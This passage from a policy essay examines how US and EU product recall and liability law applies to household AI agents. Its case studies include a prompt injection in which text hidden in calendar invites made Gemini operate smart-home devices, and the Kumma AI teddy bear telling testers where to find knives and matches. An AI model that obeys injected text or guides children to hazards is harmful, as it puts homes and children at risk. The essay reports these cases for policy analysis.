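Real households also contain several people with different rights to give orders. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) argues that a homeowner's rule, a guest's request and a warning label all reach a robot as language but should not carry the same authority. It is still unclear whether a model can keep them apart when they conflict. Researchers have started to build tests for this. In a scene from *LUDIUS* (2026), one resident asks for scissors, but another picks up the only pair before the robot gets there.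 The robot fails if it takes them out of the person's hand. *RobotValues* (2026) instead uses situations in which reasonable observers could disagree about what the robot should do.

In those situations, a regulator trying to show that the product was defective would have no agreed correct behavior to compare it with. For example, if an elderly man tells a robot to bring his car keys and his daughter has told it not to, either choice will leave somebody unhappy.

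### When someone else gives the commands

The field cases mostly involve security flaws, which let the wrong person control an agent even if it works as designed. Security flaws and bad judgement by the agent need separate treatment because their remedies differ.

The OECD's *Google Gemini AI Exploited via Calendar Invite Prompt Injection* reports that researchers got Google's Gemini assistant to operate smart-home devices through text hidden in calendar invitations. They told Google in February 2025 and published their work that August. By then, Google had added filters for suspicious text and was asking users to confirm more of the sensitive actions. The attack worked because Gemini treated a stranger's text as the owner's instruction. The lights and locks had not malfunctioned, and nobody had stolen a password.

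*One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a security flaw in DJI's Romo, a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera and a microphone. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his own Romo with a game controller, but DJI's servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could see into people's living rooms and produce floor plans of their homes.

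DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* reports that the company found the problem itself during a routine review in late January 2026, that two outside researchers then reported the same problem, and that DJI found no evidence that anyone had misused customers' data. DroneXL (2026), a news site that covers DJI, dates the automatic fixes to 8 and 10 February. The technology site The Verge made the flaw public on 14 February.

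DJI told The Verge that it had fixed the problem, but shortly afterward Azdoufal showed that thousands of vacuums were still responding to him, including the reporter's own review unit. DJI had not applied the first fix to all its servers, so, as with some of Waymo's updates, the problem continued after the company announced a repair. DroneXL's *Sammy Hacked 7,000 ROMO Vacuums. DJI Paid Him* (2026) reports that a further flaw, which let someone view a camera without its security code, lasted until late February, and that DJI said deeper changes would take another month. DJI also paid a researcher $30,000.

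In the same statement, DJI listed three security certifications for the Romo, including one to the European standard for connected consumer devices. If the vacuum already held them in January, the certifiers missed a flaw that a customer found by accident while trying to play with it.

Yarbo's robots are more dangerous because they carry blades. The company's $5,000 yard robot weighs about 200 pounds and can mow, trim or clear snow. Hollister (2026) reported in *A hacker ran me over with a robot lawn mower* that Andreas Makris, a security researcher in Germany, had found he could control Yarbo robots around the world and was tracking more than 11,000 of them. To test the machine's safety features, Hollister lay down in front of one in California while Makris drove it from Germany. The robot, in reverse with its blades off, climbed onto his chest before Makris moved it away. Makris says a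 hacker could also release the emergency stop after someone had pressed it.

The delay came more from the company's response than from engineering. When Makris first wrote to Yarbo, he couldn't find a security contact, and customer support assured him that the remote access was safe and useful. He therefore published on 7 May 2026 without giving Yarbo time to fix the problem, which security researchers generally avoid doing. A day later, Yarbo (2026) accepted that his core findings were accurate, admitted its first response had been inadequate and said it had disabled the remote connections. By its second follow-up statement, Yarbo had replaced the shared passwords with separate credentials for each robot.

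Hollister reports that each firmware update reset every robot to the same default password, erasing any better one the owner had set. According to the public vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2026-7413* (2026), the hidden access also survived a factory reset. Yarbo delivered its fix through an update too, and asked owners who had taken their robots offline to reconnect them briefly, so those who had disconnected out of caution had to trust the company again.

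Neither DJI's statement nor Yarbo's mentions telling a product safety regulator. Both cases moved much faster than the average car recall. DJI's first fix took about two weeks. Yarbo had earlier dismissed the warning, but it cut off the remote connections within about a day of publication.

These times are probably a poor guide to how long a company would take to correct a robot's bad judgement. One video of a stranger driving a mower proves the security flaw exists, and everyone agrees on what the repair should achieve. If a robot leaves pills beside a baby in some homes but not in others, one video doesn't settle whether it has a flaw, and people don't all agree on what a repair should achieve. Security researchers can also use a public numbering system for flaws and, at some companies, earn cash rewards, while a parent who notices the pills has little more than a complaint form.

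### A teddy bear and its model supplier

The behavior of Kumma, a talking teddy bear, is closer to an error of judgement. In November 2025 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published tests of several AI toys, including Kumma. FoloToy sold the bear, which ran on an OpenAI model. It told testers where to find dangerous household objects such as knives and matches, and discussed sexual subjects. Its safeguards weakened as conversations went on.

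FoloToy stopped sales within days, and OpenAI cut off the company's access for breaking OpenAI's rules. FoloToy put the bear back on sale before the end of the month, after what it described as a week of review and testing. The seller and the model supplier both acted without an order from a regulator.

A company that hosts an AI model can refuse requests from every toy that depends on it, even while the seller is still deciding what to say. Suppliers with this power are new in the history of recalls. The maker of a faulty relay can stop shipping relays but can't disable the ones already in ovens. Refusing requests could make the decision stage of a recall much shorter. It also gives the supplier a choice that used to belong to the seller or the regulator, though a seller can get around the refusal by switching to another model.

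FoloToy's return to sale after a week is harder to judge. That was enough time to block the topics testers had raised, but not long to find out what else the bear might say to a four-year-old after an hour's conversation. FoloToy also decided for itself when it had done enough, whereas an oven maker resuming sales after a CPSC recall would normally have agreed on the remedy with the agency first.

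| Case | Who found the problem | When the company knew | First remedy | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Security researchers | February 2025 | By August 2025 | August 2025 |
| Kumma | A consumer group | By November 2025 | Sales stopped within days | November 2025 |
| Romo | DJI, by its own account, then outside researchers | Late January 2026 | 8 February | 14 February |
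| Yarbo | A security researcher | Before 7 May 2026 | By 8 May | 7 May |

Only DJI claims to have found its own problem first, while the other companies learned of theirs from someone outside. No case in the table began with a hospital record or a regulator's inspection, and none involved a reported injury. This is partly because problems that companies fix silently, and injuries that nobody connects with a device, never become known.

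### The Figure lawsuit and the injuries so far

Employees may also reveal hazards. A former safety engineer sued Figure AI, a US maker of humanoid robots, claiming that it fired him after he warned that its robots could exert enough force to fracture a human skull, according to OECD's *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks*. Figure denies this and says it dismissed him for poor performance. The allegations are not evidence that the robots have hurt anyone. If the allegations proved true, the case would resemble those in which companies knew about a hazard for years before telling the CPSC, and the public would have learned of the risk only because of an employment dispute.

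In one documented injury, a humanoid robot collided with an elderly spectator at a public demonstration in the Chinese city of Chengdu, according to the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns*. The incident did not happen in a home, and the entry doesn't include the severity of the injury.

The OECD's automated monitor labels the Chengdu collision, the Figure lawsuit and the Gemini demonstration as incidents, its category for harm that has occurred. But only one injury occurred across the three cases, and according to the monitor's note on the lawsuit, no harm had happened yet. Counting these entries would therefore overstate the harm in these cases, though it would probably still greatly understate the harm that occurs in homes.

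### Why so few injuries prove little

Household assistants have already carried out billions of actions, and documented injuries are hard to find. This is the best argument for reassurance, since somebody would probably have noticed if assistants regularly started fires. But most of those actions followed set commands, so they are weak evidence of how safe an agent would be if it decided for itself how to use the oven.

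The record on humanoid robots is much thinner. Hardly any are in homes, so the lack of recorded injuries there is unsurprising.

Lack of skill also limits the harm these agents cause for now. Qwen3-VL-235B caused harm in only 3 percent of the simulated hazardous scenes because it failed at nearly everything it tried. Chang and colleagues took models trained to produce arm movements directly and trained them further on demonstrations that contained no hazards. The models got better at harmless tasks, but they also caused harm in more of the dangerous scenes, with the rate rising from 19 to 35 percent for the most capable of them. A home robot that becomes more useful with each update could likewise become more dangerous, even if no one introduces a defect.

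A rough calculation shows how this could look to an outside observer. Suppose each robot gets 20 requests a day, one request in 10,000 comes at a dangerous moment, the robot carries out the request anyway in 30 percent of those cases, and one in 100 of those mistakes injures somebody. The 30 percent is within the range of the better models in the simulated scenes, but the other figures are guesses.

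| Per year | 1,000 homes | 1 million homes |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 7.3 million | 7.3 billion |
| Requests at a dangerous moment | 730 | 730,000 |
| Dangerous requests carried out | About 220 | About 220,000 |
| Injuries | About 2 | About 2,200 |
| Reports, if people report 10 percent | One every four or five years | About 220 |

In a trial of 1,000 homes, the company could easily go a year or two without any injury reports and honestly say the robot has a clean record. The same robot in a million homes would injure about six people a day.

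## Which recall laws reach a household AI agent

A company must report injuries like these to a regulator only if the law covers its product. Legislators wrote most recall law for products with one manufacturer, but a household AI agent can easily have three.

Suppose a man says "warm up the kitchen" as he leaves for a run. An assistant from one company, running an AI model from another, turns on an oven made by a third. Plastic trays he keeps in the oven catch fire, and the smoke puts a neighbour in hospital. The oven has no fault in the usual sense, because it heated up in response to a valid command. The OECD reported in March 2026 that smart ovens had already turned on unexpectedly, though it blamed connectivity failures, not an AI's judgement.

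Each company would hold different evidence. The oven maker can see that a command arrived. The assistant provider probably has the man's words, the command and the software version. The model developer may know that its model handled a request, but not that a fire followed. How long the delay lasts depends on which company must report the fire, which one an authority can order to act, and which one can fix the problem.

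### Is an assistant a "consumer product"?

The CPSC's recall powers cover consumer products. *Product Brief The US Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2024), an overview for defence lawyers, quotes the statutory definition, which begins "any article, or component part". To count as a consumer product, the article must be made or sold for people to use in or around a home, a school or a place of recreation.

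An oven and a smart speaker clearly qualify as consumer products, and the software inside the speaker is probably a component part. When Nest and Samsung issued their recalls, the CPSC did not have to decide whether software alone counts, because both companies also sold the hardware. An assistant app downloaded to a phone is a harder case because it is not obviously an "article".

The model is even harder to classify. The CPSC could argue that the model is a component of the speaker, because the speaker can't work as an assistant without it. The developer could reply that its model never enters the home and that it sold access to a business, not a consumer. Neither argument is clearly right.

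The oven maker therefore has the clearest duty to report. One fire might not trigger it, but several unattended fires after remote commands probably would, even if the maker blamed the assistant, because a firm must report before it knows the root cause. An assistant provider that also sells the speaker has the same duty. A provider that supplies only an app might not, and the model developer probably does not.

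The oven maker has the clearest duty but the least ability to fix the problem. The CPSC could seek an order against it, and it could send out an update that blocks remote preheating. That would protect its own customers, but the assistant could still turn on other brands of oven. The assistant provider could block oven commands in all the homes it serves. The model developer could change or cut off the model behind every assistant that uses it, as OpenAI did with the talking teddy bear.

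Arguments about a company's legal role can take years. In July 2021 the CPSC brought a case to establish that Amazon was a distributor of hazardous goods that other sellers stored in its warehouses. The agency ruled against Amazon in July 2024, and Amazon sued in March 2025. No one disputed that the goods, which included hair dryers and carbon monoxide detectors, were products. The developer of an AI model could dispute both its role and whether it had supplied a product at all.

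### Physical injury, privacy and psychological harm

The CPSC also handles only certain kinds of harm. In *Keynote Remarks at Toy Fair*, its acting chairman, Feldman (2026), said that the agency's mission had always meant physical injury and that it was "not a content regulator". He excluded mental, emotional and psychological harm, as well as physical harm that does not result from "a product's physical characteristics or operation". He said the agency had enough authority over physical hazards in AI toys, and reminded manufacturers of their duty to report.

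The kitchen fire probably falls inside these limits, since the heat came from an oven in operation. But the assistant's provider could argue that its speaker worked perfectly and that the harm came from a decision. A toy that tells a child where to find matches is more likely to fall outside them, because a burn would be a physical injury but the toy's physical characteristics would not have caused it. Feldman's speech is not a binding rule, and a court or a later chairman could draw the line elsewhere.

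Feldman also said that the CPSC's data had shown no injuries to children from AI in toys. That is weak reassurance, because injury records would probably omit the toy's part in an accident.

Privacy has long been outside the CPSC's remit. When the agency announced a hearing on connected products in 2018, it said it did not consider data security and privacy problems to be product hazards. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the children's online privacy law, which Feldman cited as an existing framework for connected toys, but that law does little about a toy that gives dangerous advice.

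The narrow reading is defensible because Congress charged the CPSC with preventing injuries, and an agency with about 450 staff would struggle to judge what every toy says. Regulating speech could also raise constitutional objections. But it leaves some harms outside any agency's recall authority. In February 2026 a bipartisan group of Maryland legislators proposed a state law covering toys that use conversational AI or machine learning, according to the legal blog archive *Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC)*.

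### Bills that would treat AI as a product

Congress has done little to settle these questions. The only bill in Steptoe's selective *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) that it had enacted by 16 June 2026 was the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent.

The bill closest to product law is the *AI LEAD Act*, which U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. It would make an AI system a product under liability law. Lanphear (2025), a product liability lawyer, explains that most American courts currently hold that electronic data is not a product under strict liability. Strict liability makes a company responsible for harm from a defective product even if it took every possible care.

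Under the bill, the injured neighbour could probably sue both the assistant provider and the model developer, because a "developer" includes anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system. A court could infer a defect from the circumstances, without proof of a specific fault, if the incident was of a kind that a defect ordinarily causes. That would help when nobody can reproduce the assistant's mistake. In a design-defect claim, the neighbour would normally also have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, such as one that asked the man to confirm before heating an oven in an empty home.

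The man would count as a "deployer", which includes people who use an AI system for personal purposes. He would normally be liable only if he had substantially modified the assistant or deliberately misused it. But if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the court could hold him liable instead. The bill would also stop developers from using contracts or terms of service to limit their liability unreasonably.

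However, the bill contains no duty to report a hazard and no recall procedure. A federal or state attorney general, or the neighbour, would have to sue for an injunction, which might force a company to change the assistant. They could sue up to four years after discovering the harm and its cause, but a neighbour who believed the oven was faulty might take a long time to learn of the assistant's role.

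Newer proposals address other parts of the problem. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers when agents cause harm (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The neighbour would be such a third party. A bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would make the developers and operators of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The bill would not cover an accidental fire.

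A draft bill from Senate negotiators would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The override could cover laws like the one proposed in Maryland. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, according to an October 2026 account in Lawfare. This shows that the US government can take a hosted model out of use, but not that a safety regulator could do so after a household injury.

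### What European product safety law covers

European law depends less on whether software counts as a product. The safety assessment under the General Product Safety Regulation covers a product's learning or predictive functions and the effects other products have on it, including separate items that change how it works. An oven maker that advertises compatibility with an assistant would therefore find it hard to argue that it need not consider the assistant's effects on the oven.

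Under the EU's General Product Safety Regulation, a manufacturer that learns its product has caused a death or serious injury must notify the authorities without undue delay. After an oven fire, the oven maker might still argue that the AI assistant caused it. The regulation covers the assistant less clearly than the oven, but the EU's AI Act describes the regulation as a safety net for AI systems that the Act does not classify as high-risk. The OECD also reads the regulation as covering mental health and intangible digital components, so an EU authority has a better basis than the US Consumer Product Safety Commission for acting against a toy that harms a child psychologically.

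### What counts as recalling an AI system

The General Product Safety Regulation defines a recall as a measure to get a product back from consumers, and a withdrawal as a measure to stop a product in the supply chain from reaching them. These definitions work for an oven, but consumers cannot send back an assistant that runs in a data centre.

The AI Act defines recall more broadly, to include "taking out of service or disabling the use" of a system already supplied to users, as well as its return. A withdrawal still means keeping a system from reaching the market. Shutting down a hosted assistant's server can be both a recall and a withdrawal, because it cuts off existing and new users at once. The Act treats an update that corrects the assistant as a separate kind of corrective action, whereas American car regulators treat such a repair as a recall.

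Disabling an AI service can work quickly. On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered a halt to ChatGPT's processing of Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked access there. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April after making changes. The authority used privacy law, and it could act against one company that controlled the whole service.

For household agents, a useful definition of an AI recall would be an organised action, taken in response to a hazard, to correct, restrict or disable an AI system already in use. It would include a public record of the hazard and the affected versions. Without that record, nobody outside the company could tell a recall from an ordinary update.

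### Would the oven assistant be "high-risk"?

Most of the AI Act's safety duties apply only to high-risk systems. The provider of such a system must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it if it breaks the rules, and must report serious incidents. The provider must file most reports within 15 days of learning of the incident, or within 10 days if someone has died.

One way an AI system becomes high-risk is by being a safety component of a product that needs an outside assessment under certain EU laws. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) rewrote this test in July 2026. A system used only for convenience, automation or user assistance, with no bearing on safety, is not a safety component, but a system whose failure would endanger health and safety is one, even if the provider sells it for convenience.

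An assistant that can start a fire seems to meet the second description. It might still not be high-risk, because it is unclear whether an assistant sold separately is a "component" of the oven. The same assistant could also be high-risk with a gas oven but not with an electric one, because gas appliances generally need an outside assessment, while a manufacturer can usually assess an electric oven's safety itself. The new text disregards outside assessments that concern only radio interference, which might otherwise have brought in an oven with Wi-Fi.

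Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, reach a similar conclusion about agents in general. Most are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk.

The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products, as the Council of the EU's *Timeline* confirms. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). A company that puts a type of high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling that type without meeting the new rules until it significantly changes the design. Frequent model updates could bring an agent under the rules sooner, but only if an update counts as a significant design change.

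Different rules apply to home robots because the European Parliament and Council moved machinery out of the AI Act's main requirements. They told the Commission to write equivalent requirements, including incident reporting, into the Machinery Regulation. Those should apply by 2 August 2028, more than 18 months after the rest of the regulation.

### Who would supervise three companies?

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that when an agent is built on another company's model, the agent and the model are regulated separately, each with its own duties. In the oven example, a national authority would supervise the assistant and the European Commission would supervise the model. The Commission can ask a developer that breaks the model rules to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine it for refusing. Those rules are mainly about documentation,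 copyright and large-scale risks, so one oven fire would probably not trigger them.

If one company makes both the model and the assistant, as Google does with Gemini for Home, the Commission's AI Office supervises the assistant's compliance with the AI Act, except for systems related to products under the listed safety laws. The AI Office can order access to the system and make the company keep its data, which an investigator of an oven fire would need most. When a national authority asks the office to look into a case, the office has up to four months to say whether it will act, about as long as the CPSC's target for a complete preliminary determination.

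| | Oven maker | Assistant provider | Model developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must report in the US | Yes, if its information points to a hazard | Yes if it sells the speaker, unclear for an app | Probably not |
| CPSC can seek a recall order | Yes | Yes for the speaker, unclear for an app | Probably not |
| Must report in the EU | Yes, for serious accidents its oven caused | Probably, under general product safety law | Only for serious incidents with the most powerful models |
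| EU authority can act | Yes | Probably | Yes, if it breaks the model rules |
| Homes it can protect | Those with its ovens | Those with its assistant | Those with any product using its model |

### Security reports and compensation

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of connected products and software, sets shorter reporting deadlines. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product or that a severe security incident has occurred, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The Act's other requirements start on 11 December 2027. The Digital Omnibus on AI did not amend the Act.

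The kitchen fire would not trigger this reporting duty, because nobody attacked anything. The security flaw in DJI's robot vacuums might not have triggered it either, because the duty depends on reliable evidence that a malicious person has exploited the flaw, and DJI said it had found no misuse. A calendar invitation that tricked an assistant into opening a family's front door would much more clearly trigger the duty.

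The EU's new Product Liability Directive deals with compensation. Member countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and holds the maker of a defective component liable alongside the maker of the whole product. A company can also be liable for a defect that arises after sale if it still controls the software through updates.

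The neighbour could ask a court to order the companies to disclose evidence. If a company refused, the court would presume its product was defective. The court could make the same presumption if the technology made proof excessively difficult and a defect was likely. A speaker bought in November 2026 would fall under the old rules, although a substantial later update could make it count as a new product.

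| EU law | Date | Effect on the oven example |
|---|---|---|
| General Product Safety Regulation | Since 13 December 2024 | Accident reports and recalls |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Since 11 September 2026 | Only if an attacker was involved |
| Product Liability Directive | Products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Compensation from any of the three companies whose product was defective |
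| AI Act, high-risk systems in products | From 2 August 2028 | Only if the assistant is a safety component of a listed product |

### How to divide responsibility

One answer is to extend product law to AI systems, as the AI LEAD Act and the European liability directive do for compensation. Extending it to recalls would let the CPSC apply familiar duties and remedies to the assistant. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that rules designed for discrete products suit agents. The AI Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes on sale and that its risks stay fairly stable, but neither assumption holds for agents. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an AI agent that Anthropic set up to run a vending machine. An improved version did much better in the company's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters it lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation.

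This objection is strong against a single test before sale but weaker against recalls. A regulator needs to know which version caused the hazard and in what circumstances, but the product can keep changing. Waymo's recalls identified particular software faults in cars that met different conditions every day. Extending product law would probably help more with reporting and correction than with certification.

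Another approach is to regulate what an agent can do, whichever model it runs. Nannini and colleagues argue that a provider should start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. They also want limits on an agent's privileges to be enforced outside the model, so that the model can't bypass them. In the kitchen, the assistant might need someone's confirmation before heating an oven in an empty home.

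A permitted action can still be dangerous. If the man had been at home and confirmed the command without thinking about the trays, the fire would have started anyway. Frequent confirmations would also teach people to approve without reading. A limit can still be worthwhile without preventing every accident, and engineers can test it separately from the model, so it need not change with every update. This argument is convincing for ovens and locks, which accept few commands, but much less so for a robot with hands, because almost anything it picks up could hurt someone if put in the wrong place.

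The remaining approach divides liability along the chain of companies. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) analyses AI agents using the law and economics of people who act on someone else's behalf. The person giving the instructions usually knows less than the agent about what it is doing. Ordinary monitoring and penalties may also work poorly on software that makes very fast decisions that are hard to interpret. Kolt therefore calls for new technical and legal systems to make agents' actions visible and assign liability for them.

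But when three companies are involved, each can blame the other two, and a victim may be unable to prove which was responsible. Suppose an assistant causes ten fires a year, each costing $300,000, and victims prove their case in one out of five. The companies would pay $600,000 a year for $3 million of damage. A safeguard costing $1 million a year would save the public money but cost the companies more than it saved them.

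Making the companies jointly liable would solve much of this problem. The victim could collect from any liable company, and the companies could divide the cost among themselves. The rules on presumed defects in the European directive and the AI LEAD Act would also raise the share of cases that victims win. In the example, the safeguard would pay for itself once victims won more than a third of their cases. A small oven maker might still pay for a much larger model developer's mistake, unless it had the money and records to recover its costs from the developer.

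Compensation alone would not warn other homes with the same assistant. In the United States, the simplest way to do that would be to put the duty to report on the company that operates the agent, even if it sells no hardware, because it has the request, the command and the version number. The existing duty has a threshold and gives a company time to investigate when it is unsure, which would help address any objection that companies might have to report thousands of trivial mistakes.
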